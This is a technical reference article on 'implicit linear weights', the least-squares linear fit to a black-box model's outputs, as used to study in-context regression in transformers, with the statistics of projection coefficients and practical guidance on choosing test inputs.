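# Implicit linear weights: summarising a black-box predictor by the linear function that best fits its outputs

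## Background: predictors whose weights cannot be read

Implicit linear weights summarise a predictor that has no readable rule of its own. They are the coefficients of a linear function fitted by least squares to the model's outputs on many test inputs. Researchers treat the model as if it used these coefficients as its weights. Some papers call them "implied" or "induced" weights. The method became known through research on transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, especially those that do regression from examples in their prompt.

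In that setting, the prompt contains pairs (x, y), where x is a list of numbers and y is a label, followed by a new x whose label the transformer predicts. If the labels follow a linear rule, the prediction can be very accurate, but the coefficients behind it cannot be read from the network's parameters. Training fixes the parameters, so they are the same for every prompt, while the right coefficients change from one prompt to the next. Anything that acts as a weight vector must therefore arise in the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes as it processes the prompt. It may not appear there as a list of coefficients, because the computation may be spread over many hidden coordinates, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

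Below, "weights" means coefficients on the inputs x. Practitioners also call a network's parameters its weights, but we call them only "parameters".

### In-context learning

In-context learning means predicting from labelled examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. The labelled examples are the context. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with the language model GPT-3, which can translate a French word into English after a prompt with a few other French words and their translations. In symbols, the prediction is

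$$\hat y = T_\theta(C, x), \qquad C = \big((x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)\big),$$

where T is the network, θ its parameters, C the context and x the new input, or query. Training sets θ once, over a great many prompts. After that only C and x vary.

This setting now occurs outside the laboratory. TabFM, a transformer from Google Research with about 400 million parameters, takes up to 16,384 labelled rows of a table as context and predicts the labels of new rows in a single pass. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM*, trained it entirely on synthetic tables, and it ranks first among untuned models of its kind on a benchmark of 51 real datasets, 13 of them regression problems. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on a competing model, such systems have over the last year displaced gradient-boosted trees, the long-standing default, as the strongest predictors on standard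 small and medium-sized benchmarks. An ordinary regression fitted to a table of house sales gives a coefficient for floor area, but one of these transformers, given the same table, returns only predicted prices.

### A test bed of random linear functions

With a language model it is hard to tell whether the examples in a prompt teach it a new task or merely pick out one from its training data. Garg and colleagues removed the ambiguity by working with a problem that statisticians can solve exactly. A linear function multiplies each coordinate of the input by a fixed weight and adds the products:

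$$f(x) = w \cdot x = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d .$$

For each prompt, they drew a 20-dimensional weight vector w and a series of inputs, with every coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution, and computed the labels y = w·x without noise. They then trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters, from scratch and without any text, to predict each label from the pairs before it. The training loss averaged the squared error over all positions in the prompt, so one trained model can handle contexts of any length up to 40 pairs. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, for a total of 32 million weight vectors.

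Garg and colleagues scaled the error so that a predictor that always answers zero scores 1. The model's error was 0.02 with 20 examples, just enough to determine w, and 0.0006 with 40. Memorising the training weight vectors cannot explain this, because even the best of those 32 million vectors would give an error of around 0.2. The model must compute its answer from the context, for a w that was not in its training data.

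They also pointed out that if the context is held fixed, the model's output is a function of the query alone, and one can evaluate that function at any query. The rest of the method depends on this observation.

### What textbook rules do with the same examples

Linear regression suits this kind of study because the rules that solve it have short formulas. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n example inputs, and let y be the vector of their labels.

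Least squares picks the w that minimises the sum of squared errors on the examples:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2, \qquad w_{\text{LS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

The inverse exists only if the example inputs span all d dimensions, which takes at least d of them. With fewer, many vectors fit the examples equally well, and minimum-norm least squares takes the shortest of these:

$$w_{\text{MN}} = (X^\top X)^{+} X^\top y .$$

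The plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. When the ordinary inverse exists, the two formulas give the same result.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of w, with a strength λ that the user sets:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad w_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y ,$$

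where I is the identity matrix. A larger λ pulls the weights towards zero. This is the right thing to do when the labels are noisy: if the true weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise is normal with variance σ², then λ = σ²/τ² gives the smallest expected squared error. As λ shrinks to zero the solution approaches the minimum-norm one, which is why Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, call the latter "ridgeless". (They average the squared errors where the formula above sums them, so their λ appears multiplied by n. A value of λ from one paper does not carry over to another without a check.)

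Gradient descent gets to its answer by steps. It starts from w = 0 and moves against the slope of the average squared error, conventionally halved. One step of size η gives

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n} X^\top y = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i, \qquad w_1 \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x).$$

The prediction on the right is a sum of the example labels, each multiplied by the inner product of its input with the query. Attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer's prompt, also forms weighted sums over the examples. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave parameter values with which a single simplified attention layer performs exactly this gradient descent step. With small enough steps, gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm solution as the number of steps grows. Hastie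 and colleagues give a short proof. Every step adds a combination of the example inputs to w, so w stays in the subspace they span, which contains only one least-squares solution, the one with the smallest norm.

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the examples alone do not determine w, and each rule gives a different way of choosing it. For example, suppose the inputs have three dimensions and the context contains two pairs, (1, 0, 0) with label 2 and (1, 1, 0) with label 3. Every vector of the form (2, 1, c) fits both pairs exactly, because both inputs are zero in the third coordinate. The table gives each rule's weights, its answers on the two examples, and its prediction for the new input (0, 1, 1).

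| Rule | Weights | Answers on the examples (labels 2 and 3) | Prediction for (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm least squares | (2, 1, 0) | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (1.4, 0.8, 0) | 1.4 and 2.2 | 0.8 |
| One gradient step, η = 1 | (2.5, 1.5, 0) | 2.5 and 4 | 1.5 |
| Another perfect fit, c = 4 | (2, 1, 4) | 2 and 3 | 5 |

The three named rules put zero on the third coordinate, about which the context holds no information, and disagree on the other two. Ridge regression and the single gradient step do not reproduce the examples. The disagreement shrinks as the number of noiseless examples grows. Least squares recovers the true w exactly from d independent examples, a fixed ridge penalty matters less, and for standard normal inputs even the single step with η = 1 approaches w, though slowly. (Garg and colleagues used this single-step estimate as one of their weak baselines.)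 The rules are therefore easiest to tell apart on short contexts.

Having fewer examples than input dimensions also limits how well any rule can predict. For standard normal inputs and noiseless labels, Hastie and colleagues show that the minimum-norm solution fitted to n examples in d dimensions misses, on average, a fraction 1 − n/d of the squared length of the true weight vector w. With 10 examples in 20 dimensions, that is half. A large prediction error on a short context therefore does not necessarily mean that the algorithm is bad.

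### Fitting weights to the outputs

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, turned the function of the query into a measurement. Fix a context. Draw m unlabelled test inputs x′₁, …, x′ₘ, give each one to the model as the query, and record the outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷₘ. The implicit linear weights are then

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (\hat y_i - w \cdot x'_i)^2 .$$

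This is again least squares, with the model's own outputs in place of the labels. The fit does not use the true labels of the test inputs, so ŵ reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its successes. If a transformer performed ridge regression with λ = 1 on the two pairs in the table, the fit would return (1.4, 0.8, 0). That is the correct description of the transformer, even though (2, 1, 0) matches the examples better. The fit can still have a unique answer when the context holds only two pairs, because the user decides how many test inputs to draw and can easily draw more than d.

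Each ŵ belongs to one context, so new examples require a new fit. "Linear" in the name refers only to the query. Even when the prediction is perfectly linear in the query, the weights depend on the context in a complicated way. Zhao notes this for ridge regression, where the inverse in the formula involves all the example inputs at once.

A transformer's output may not be linear in the query, in which case ŵ describes the linear function closest to it on the test inputs. Akyürek and colleagues used ŵ to compare a trained transformer with the textbook rules, and found the transformer close to least squares on noiseless data.

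Another way to recover a hidden weight vector is to differentiate the output with respect to the query, as both Garg and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues did. The derivative equals w everywhere and agrees with the fit if the function is exactly linear, but it changes from query to query if the function is curved. The fit returns a single vector for the whole set of test inputs in either case. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) instead trains a transformer to output the weight vector in place of the label. This suits a model built for the purpose, but it can't be applied to an existing model that returns only labels.

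### The difference from a linear probe

Readers who know some interpretability research may confuse implicit linear weights with a "linear probe", a linear model that researchers train on a network's hidden activations to recover a property chosen beforehand. The early examples in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), are attempts to extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. More recently, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) fits a ridge regression for each layer of a language model to predict a word's base form (*walk* for *walked*) or its inflection from the activations at that word.

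A probe and the fit for implicit linear weights both use the ridge formula given above, but on different data. A probe predicts labels supplied by the researcher from hidden activations, while the fit for implicit linear weights predicts the model's outputs from test inputs. A successful probe shows that the information is available inside the network, but not that the network uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses. Implicit linear weights describe the network's outputs without requiring access to its internals, so they do not show where or how the network arrives at its answer.

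Akyürek and colleagues fitted linear weights to a transformer's outputs and, in the same paper, trained probes to recover the least-squares weight vector from its hidden states. They had to specify that vector in advance as the probes' target, whereas fitting weights to the outputs does not assume any particular algorithm.

*Learning without training* (2025) is another source of confusion. It expresses the effect of a context as a change to the parameters of one of the network's layers, so that the altered network gives the same output without the context. Those parameters are weights in the engineers' sense, not coefficients on the inputs.

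The fitted vector ŵ can help answer two questions. The first is how the model weighs its inputs. With the house sales in the context, the coefficient on floor area estimates how much the predicted price rises per extra square metre when the other columns stay the same, and interpreting it requires no theory of how the transformer works. The second is which algorithm the model resembles. Answering this requires comparing ŵ with the weights that candidate algorithms, such as ridge regression with a particular λ, produce from the same context. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) lists least squares, ridge regression and Lasso (which penalises the absolute size of the weights) among the procedures that transformers can implement in context. On a long, noiseless context, several of these procedures give nearly the same vector.

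## What the fitted weights measure when the model is not linear

The fit recovers the weights of a linear rule such as ridge regression exactly, but many predictors are not linear in the query. A tabular transformer may predict that an extra square metre adds more to the price of a small flat than to the price of a large house, and then no single coefficient on floor area is right for both. Least squares still returns a single coefficient, and its value depends on both the model and the test inputs.

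### The target of the fit

Hold the context fixed and write f(x) for the model's output on the query x. As the number of test inputs grows, averages over the sample approach expectations over the input distribution, written E. The fitted coefficients then approach the ones that minimise the expected squared error. With an intercept a and slope vector b, these are

$$(a, b) = \arg\min_{a,\,b} \; E\big[(f(x) - a - b \cdot x)^2\big].$$

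Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = E[f(x)] − b·E[x]. Setting the derivatives with respect to the entries of b to zero gives E[x(f(x) − a − b·x)] = 0. Substituting a into this second condition turns the expectations into covariances, Cov(x) b = Cov(x, f(x)), so that

$$b = \mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}\, \mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x)).$$

Cov(x) is the matrix of covariances among the inputs, and Cov(x, f(x)) is the vector of each input's covariance with the output. Without an intercept the same steps give

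$$b = E[x x^\top]^{-1} E[x f(x)].$$

Statisticians call these projection coefficients. As Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assumption Lean Regression*, the definition requires only that the inputs and the output have finite second moments and that no input is an exact linear combination of the others. If one is, Cov(x) has no inverse, as the textbook chapter *The Truth about Linear Regression* explains. The function f does not have to be linear. For a finite sample of random inputs, the estimate is in general slightly biased, but it converges to the projection coefficients as the sample grows, a standard result that *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) restates.

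Akyürek and colleagues use a formula with no intercept. This makes no difference in their main experiments, because the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, which has mean zero and Cov(x) equal to the identity matrix. Both formulas then reduce to b = E[x f(x)], the average of the input multiplied by the output.

If the inputs do not have mean zero, the two formulas can give very different weights. Suppose a model answers 1 to every query and the single input has mean 1 and variance 1. With an intercept, the fit gives a slope of 0 and an intercept of 1, which matches the model exactly. Without an intercept, the line must pass through the origin and can only get near 1 by sloping upwards, so the slope is E[x]/E[x²] = 1/2 and the model appears to use its input when it does not.

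### The residual and R-squared

The residual, r(x) = f(x) − a − b·x, is what the linear function misses. The two conditions from the derivation become E[r(x)] = 0 and E[x_j r(x)] = 0 for every input x_j, so the residual averages zero and is uncorrelated with every input. Berk and colleagues stress that these properties follow from the fit and are not assumptions about the data. The properties hold for every f, however curved, so finding no correlation between residuals and inputs is no evidence that the linear summary is good.

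The residual can still depend on the inputs. For a line fitted to real data, *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) splits the gap between a response and the line into nonlinearity, which is the distance from the line to the true curve, and noise, which is the scatter of the responses around that curve. A transformer that predicts without random sampling gives the same answer each time it receives the same context and query, so its residual is entirely nonlinearity and can be calculated from x and f.

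Communications engineers use the same split, called the Bussgang decomposition after Julian Bussgang's 1952 technical report, to study amplifiers and other devices that distort a signal. In *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems*, Demir and Björnson (2020) write the output as a multiple of the input plus a distortion term, and note that only one multiple leaves the distortion uncorrelated with the input. They warn that the distortion is still not independent of the input, although engineers often treat it as independent noise to get a lower bound on performance.

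Because b·x and r(x) have no correlation, their variances add up to the variance of the output. R-squared is the linear part's share:

$$R^2 = \frac{b^\top \mathrm{Cov}(x)\, b}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

R-squared equals 1 if the model is linear on the test inputs and 0 if the best linear fit is constant. It is undefined when the model's output is constant, because there is no variance to explain. Some papers, such as *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025), report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus R-squared.

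This definition assumes that the linear fit includes an intercept. Without one, the residual may have a non-zero mean, and some statistical software reports the share of the mean square, E[f(x)²], as R-squared instead. For the model that always outputs 1, the line x/2 accounts for half of the mean square, so the software would report an R-squared of 0.5 even though the model's output does not depend on its input.

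### A cube, a square and a kink

Three functions of a single input show how much the fit can vary. Let x be standard normal, so that x², x⁴ and x⁶ have averages 1, 3 and 15, and every odd power has average 0.

For f(x) = x³ the slope is

$$b = \frac{E[x \cdot x^3]}{E[x^2]} = \frac{3}{1} = 3.$$

The line 3x has variance 9 and the output has variance 15, so R-squared is 9/15 = 0.60. The residual is x³ − 3x, which equals −2 at x = 1, 2 at x = 2 and 18 at x = 3. It is uncorrelated with x, but far from the centre it grows much faster than the line.

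For f(x) = x², the slope is E[x³]/E[x²] = 0, because the output falls with x below zero and rises with x above it, and the two trends cancel. The best line is flat at height 1, and R-squared is 0, even though x completely determines the output. A model can therefore rely heavily on an input whose fitted weight is zero.

The function max(0, x), known as ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. Only the positive half of the inputs contributes to E[x f(x)], so the fitted slope is 0.5. The output has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 and mean square 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34 and R-squared is 0.25/0.34 ≈ 0.73. The function has slope 0 for negative x and slope 1 for positive x, so the fitted weight of 0.5 does not describe the model's behaviour at any particular input.

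### The average gradient

The fitted slope of 0.5 for max(0, x) is the average of its derivative, which is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half. The fitted slope also equals the average derivative for x³, whose derivative 3x² averages 3, and for x², whose derivative 2x averages 0.

For normal inputs this always holds, by a result called Stein's lemma. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (2024), which generalises the proof, credits it to a 1981 paper by the statistician Charles Stein. If x is normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and f is differentiable (kinks are harmless) with a finite average gradient, then

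$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x)) = \Sigma\, E[\nabla f(x)].$$

The gradient ∇f(x) lists the output's derivative with respect to each input. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ turns the left side into the projection formula for b, so b = E[∇f(x)].

The proof for a single input takes one line. A normal density p with mean μ and variance σ² satisfies p′(x) = −(x − μ)p(x)/σ², and therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x))}{\sigma^2} = \int f(x)\, \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2}\, p(x)\, dx = -\int f(x)\, p'(x)\, dx = \int f'(x)\, p(x)\, dx = E[f'(x)].$$

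The third equality follows from integration by parts. Demir and Björnson give this argument for inputs with mean zero. With several independent inputs, one can apply the argument to each in turn, and a linear change of variables extends the argument to correlated inputs.

When the test inputs are normally distributed, each weight is the average rate at which the output changes when that input increases slightly and the others stay fixed, even if the model is not linear. Garg and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues took derivatives at individual queries. By the lemma, the average of these derivatives over many normally distributed queries approaches the same vector as the fitted weights do. Belrose and Rigg use the lemma to compute the best linear approximation of a network directly from its parameters.

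Demir and Björnson work through an example with a jump, the sign function, which returns −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. On standard normal inputs, its fitted slope is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist in the ordinary sense, so the lemma holds only if we count the jump as an infinitely narrow spike in the derivative. Decision trees behave the same way because their outputs change only in jumps. Software that differentiates such a model at sampled points would give an average gradient of zero, while the fit still shows that the output tends to rise.

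If the inputs do not have mean zero, the fitted weights can be read as average gradients only if the fit includes an intercept. The model that always outputs 1 has gradient zero everywhere, but the fit without an intercept gave it a weight of 0.5, and the inputs in that example could have been normally distributed.

### Inputs that are not normal

The proof depends on the relation between p′ and p, which only the normal density satisfies. With other inputs, the slope and the average gradient can differ.

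For the same cube with x uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, the averages of x², x⁴ and x⁶ are 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7. The slope is (1/5)/(1/3) = 0.6, and R-squared is 0.6² × (1/3)/(1/7) = 0.84. The average of the derivative 3x² is 1, so the slope understates the average gradient by 40 per cent, even though the fit accounts for more of the variance than it did on normal inputs.

A theorem by the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki shows where the difference comes from. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, states it as follows. For a single continuous input, the slope is a weighted average of the derivative,

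$$b = \int f'(t)\, w(t)\, dt, \qquad w(t) = \frac{E\big[x - E[x] \,\big|\, x > t\big]\; P(x > t)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

The weighting function w is never negative and integrates to one. It peaks at the mean of the inputs and falls to zero at the ends of their range. If x is normal, w is the normal density itself, so the slope is the average gradient. If x is uniform on [−1, 1], the density is 1/2 but w(t) = ¾(1 − t²), so gradients at the centre get one and a half times the weight they would in a plain average, and those near the ends get almost none. The cube is steepest at the ends, so its fitted slope is lower than its average gradient.

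*Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function*, a 2018 paper on a related estimator, attributes the gap between such a slope and the plain average gradient entirely to the covariance between the weighting and the gradient. In the uniform example, that covariance is −0.4. The slope and the average gradient are equal, whatever the distribution, when the gradient is constant or varies in a way unrelated to the weighting.

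Kunievsky shows that with several inputs, the coefficient on one input is still a weighted average of the output's derivative with respect to that input, provided that the input's expected value given the other inputs is a linear function of them. Independent inputs and jointly normal inputs both meet this condition. When it fails, the coefficient shrinks and gains a bias term that can be unrelated to how the model uses the input.

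A small example shows the bias. Let x₁ be standard normal, and let x₂ = x₁² + e, where e is also standard normal and independent of x₁. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁², which does not use x₂. The two inputs have zero covariance, x₂ has variance 3, and the covariance of x₂ with the output is 2. The fit therefore gives weight 0 to x₁, the only input the model uses, and weight 2/3 to x₂. x₂ gets weight because it is correlated with x₁², which a linear function of x₁ cannot represent. R-squared is also 2/3, so the fit does not look obviously wrong.

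Demir and Björnson describe an engineering counterpart in which a receiver distorts the signal from each of its antennas separately. If the signals are normally distributed, the best linear fit to each output puts weight only on that antenna's own signal. Otherwise, they note, it generally puts weight on the other antennas' signals too.

If the house-price model is linear, the fitted floor-area coefficient is exactly the change in predicted price per extra square metre, with the other columns unchanged. If the model is not linear, the coefficient is at best a weighted average of such changes, and it may not even be that when the columns are related nonlinearly to one another.

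### The same model on different inputs

The table collects the examples and adds three more. N(μ, σ²) stands for the normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

| Model | Test inputs | Slope | Average gradient | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | N(0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| x³ | N(0, 4) | 12 | 12 | 0.60 |
| x³ | N(1, 0.01) | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.98 |
| x³ | uniform on [−1, 1] | 0.6 | 1 | 0.84 |
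| x² | N(0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | N(3, 1) | 6 | 6 | 0.95 |
| max(0, x) | N(0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

Doubling the spread of the inputs, from N(0, 1) to N(0, 4), quadruples the slope of the cube but leaves R-squared at 0.60, because doubling x multiplies x³ by eight, so the graph keeps its shape and only the units on its axes change. R-squared measures how well a line fits on one input distribution and does not indicate how far the weights will move on another. Conversely, the cube has almost the same slope on N(0, 1) and N(1, 0.01), but on the wide distribution the slope averages very unequal gradients, while on the narrow one it is close to the gradient at every input.

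Econometricians studied this dependence long before anyone applied least squares to transformers. Halbert White gave the first systematic treatment of regression as an approximation to an unknown curve that need not be a line, in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (*International Economic Review*, 1980). According to Buja and colleagues, White proved there that a certain formula for the standard errors of the coefficients remains correct in large samples even if the curve is not linear. They consider this result much less widely known than his work on unequal noise from the same year, which made the formula famous.

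Buja and colleagues developed White's approach into a general account of what slopes mean when the model behind them is wrong. On the role of the inputs, they write, "When models are approximations, it matters where the approximation is made". An earlier version of the article, which Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) circulated as *Models as Approximations, Part I*, states the proposition that, for a given curve, the least-squares coefficients depend on the input distribution if and only if the curve is nonlinear. One direction follows from the projection formula. If f(x) = c + w·x, then Cov(x, f(x)) = Cov(x) w, so the fit returns w on any inputs. For the other direction, if the inputs are tightly concentrated around one point, the slope is close to the gradient there. A smooth curved function has different gradients at different points, so the slope depends on where the inputs are concentrated.

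The narrow normal distribution in the table shows a related effect that the 2014 version also describes: a curve looks straighter over a short range. A researcher who queries a model only on inputs close to one another may find an R-squared near 1 and conclude that the model is linear, when it is linear only there. (Shrinking the range around zero would not help with the cube. Its gradient at zero is zero, and R-squared stays at 0.60 for every normal distribution centred there.)

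Berk and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. Suppose income depends on education through the same curve for men and women, but the two groups differ in how education is distributed. An analyst who fits a line to each group will find different slopes and may conclude that employers reward education differently by sex, when the slopes differ only because the groups are distributed differently along the curve. Someone who fits weights to a single transformer on two sets of test inputs could similarly mistake a difference between the inputs for a change in the model's behaviour. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the argument to other kinds of regression, where the best parameters also depend on where the inputs fall if the fitted form is wrong.

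When the model is not linear, the least-squares slope can still be read as a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of points. Buja and colleagues propose this interpretation in reply to the statistician David Freedman, who objected in 2006 that it was unclear why applied workers should care about the variance of an estimate of "the wrong parameter". They quote him in the 2014 version and answer that the parameter is not wrong in itself but lacks a useful interpretation. With a single input, each pair of independently drawn values x and x′ gives a slope, (f(x) − f(x′))/(x − x′), and the least-squares slope is the average of these slopes, with each pair weighted by (x − x′)². This interpretation does not involve derivatives, and it holds for functions with jumps and for every input distribution with finite variance. With several inputs, it holds after one subtracts from the input of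 interest its best linear prediction from the others.

The pairwise reading describes how the output differs between inputs in the test set, not the effect of changing one variable while the others stay fixed. In the example with x₁ and x₂, pairs that differ in x₂ also tend to differ in x₁², and the weight of 2/3 on x₂ correctly reflects the accompanying difference in output.

Implicit linear weights therefore depend on both the model and the input distribution. A candidate algorithm such as ridge regression has the same weights on any test inputs, because it is linear in the query. For a nonlinear model, the distance between its implicit weights and the candidate's can change with the choice of test inputs, even when the model and its context stay fixed. The econometricians mostly had to use the distribution their data came with, but someone who can query a model can choose the distribution.

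## Choosing test inputs and fitting the weights

Anyone who can query a model can compute its implicit linear weights in five steps:

1. Fix a context, including the order of its examples.
2. Choose an input distribution and draw T test inputs from it.
3. Give the model each test input as a separate query, always with the same context, and record the outputs.
4. Fit a linear function to the T outputs by least squares.
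5. Repeat with new contexts and average the comparison of interest, such as the distance to a candidate algorithm's weights.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapts the procedure from Akyürek and colleagues and writes it in matrix form. Each step leaves some choices open.

### The context and the queries

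Ridge regression ignores the order of the examples, but a neural network may not. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time, on the same regression problems as their transformer. The LSTM's predictions fitted recent examples better than early ones, so reordering the examples would change the linear weights fitted to its outputs.

Each of the T test inputs becomes a separate prediction task. If they shared one prompt, the model could use earlier inputs when answering later ones, and the outputs would not come from a single function of the query. Some tabular models accept many new rows at once. To check whether those rows affect one another, one can send a few of them individually and compare the answers with those from the full batch.

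### The input distribution

Test inputs usually come from the training distribution, which in most work on linear regression is the standard normal that Garg and colleagues used. Fu and colleagues gave each context its own covariance matrix and drew its test inputs with the same matrix. In *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained separate transformers on inputs from a cube, from a normal distribution and from the surface of a sphere, and queried each one on inputs from the distribution it was trained on.

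Training rewards accuracy only on inputs like the training data, so weights fitted on such inputs describe the model under the conditions it was trained for. If the inputs are normally distributed, the weights also equal the average gradient of the model's output with respect to those inputs.

Testing on a wider distribution of inputs shows whether the weights stay the same outside the training range. If they change, the model is not linear over the wider range, but the cause may be poor extrapolation rather than curvature in the range that matters to users. Fitting the two ranges separately is better than pooling them, because pairs of inputs that are far apart have more influence on a least-squares fit, so the outer inputs would dominate.

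Some input distributions don't reveal all of the model's behaviour. Suppose a model computes f(x) = ‖x‖(w·x), where ‖x‖ is the length of x. If every test input has length 1, f(x) equals w·x and the linear fit has an R-squared of 1, even though doubling an input quadruples the output.

Test inputs taken from a real table, such as one of house sales, keep the correlations between columns, so floor area and number of rooms rise together and their separate weights are hard to estimate. Drawing each column independently removes this problem and the bias that nonlinear relations between columns can cause. But it also produces unrealistic houses, such as one with 300 square metres and a single room, and the model's predictions for them may be of little interest.

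### The intercept

An intercept matters most when the inputs do not have mean zero. Without one, a model that always outputs 1 gets a false slope. For example, if x comes from N(2, 1), the fitted slope is 2/5 = 0.4 instead of 0.

Fu and colleagues, like Akyürek and colleagues, leave the intercept out. Even when the inputs have mean zero, so that this does not bias the weights, any constant in the model's output becomes part of the residual and makes the weights less precise. Including an intercept reduces precision about as much as losing one test input, so there is little reason to omit it. The fitted intercept is also informative, since it should be zero if the model matches a candidate such as ridge regression without an intercept.

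### Directions in which the test inputs do not vary

If the test inputs do not vary in some direction, the outputs cannot determine the weight in that direction. Suppose one column of the house-price table records whether the house has a pool, and 1 per cent of houses do. With 200 test inputs, there is a 13 per cent chance that none has a pool. In that case the column is all zeros, and any weight on it fits the outputs equally well.

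If the input distribution puts positive probability on a hyperplane (a flat subspace one dimension smaller than the whole space), all the test inputs may fall in it. No method can then recover the part of the weight vector at right angles to the hyperplane, and that part affects the prediction for any new input outside it. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) identifies this as the main obstacle to estimating weights from random inputs.

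If the test inputs do not vary in some direction, the weight in that direction cannot be determined from them, and software that returns the minimum-norm solution sets it to zero. The remedy is to draw inputs that vary in that direction, or to report the weight as unknown.

### A small penalty

Nearly collinear inputs cause a milder form of the same problem. The fit has a unique solution, but small changes in the outputs move it a long way. A ridge penalty stabilises it. Write Z for the matrix whose rows are the test inputs, ŷ for the vector of outputs and γ for the strength of the penalty:

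$$\hat w_\gamma = (Z^\top Z + \gamma I)^{-1} Z^\top \hat y .$$

Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011) note in *Random design analysis of ridge regression* that any positive penalty makes the solution unique but also changes what the fit estimates. For inputs with mean zero, the weight along a principal direction with input variance v is multiplied by about v/(v + γ/T).

Yan and colleagues use γ = 10⁻⁵ with 200 test inputs, so γ/T is 5 × 10⁻⁸. A direction with variance 1 loses 5 parts in 100 million, while one with variance 5 × 10⁻⁸ loses half its weight. (They fit coefficients on functions of the query's distance to each example, and these functions nearly coincide when two examples lie close together.)

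The penalty γ is part of the measurement and is separate from the λ of any ridge regression the model may be performing on its context. If γ is too large, a transformer that performs plain least squares would appear to perform ridge regression. For example, with 200 standard normal test inputs, γ = 20 shrinks every weight by about 9 per cent.

### How many test inputs

If the model is exactly linear, d linearly independent test inputs are enough to recover its weights exactly. Otherwise, the fitted weights depend on which inputs are drawn, even if the model's outputs contain no noise. For example, the best linear fit to f(x) = x³ over the standard normal distribution has a slope of 3, but a fit to the test inputs −1, 0 and 1 has a slope of 1, and a fit to −2, 0 and 2 has a slope of 4. Buja and colleagues call this effect a "conspiracy" of nonlinearity and random inputs.

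To see how large the scatter is, let b be the weights that the fit would approach with unlimited test inputs, and r the vector of residuals from that ideal fit. For inputs with mean zero and no intercept,

$$\hat w - b = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top r .$$

Suppose the residuals behave like independent noise with variance s². The expected squared error is then s² times the expected sum of the diagonal entries of (ZᵀZ)⁻¹. For standard normal inputs this has an exact value:

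$$E\lVert \hat w - b\rVert^2 = \frac{s^2 d}{T - d - 1}.$$

| Test inputs T | Expected squared error, d = 8 | Expected squared error, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 s² | no unique fit |
| 16 | 1.14 s² | no unique fit |
| 40 | 0.26 s² | 1.05 s² |
| 200 | 0.042 s² | 0.11 s² |
| 1,000 | 0.0081 s² | 0.020 s² |

Using twice as many inputs as dimensions is therefore not enough unless the residual is tiny. Fu and colleagues ask for T to be much larger than d.

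Mourtada shows that, with independent noise, no input distribution can bring the error below s²d/(T − d + 1). For d = 8, this bound is 0.89 s² at T = 16 and 0.041 s² at T = 200, so the normal distribution is close to the best one to draw inputs from. Mourtada measures prediction error, which equals the squared distance between weight vectors only when the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The two measures differ in the ill-conditioned experiments of Fu and colleagues, where the inputs have variance 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. A weight's squared error is inversely proportional to the input variance in its direction, so it is 100 times as large in the directions with variance 1 as in those with variance 100.

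R-squared gives a way to choose T. For standard normal inputs, the squared length of b is R² times the variance of the output, and s² is the rest of that variance. The squared error relative to the squared length of b is therefore

$$\frac{1 - R^2}{R^2} \cdot \frac{d}{T - d - 1}.$$

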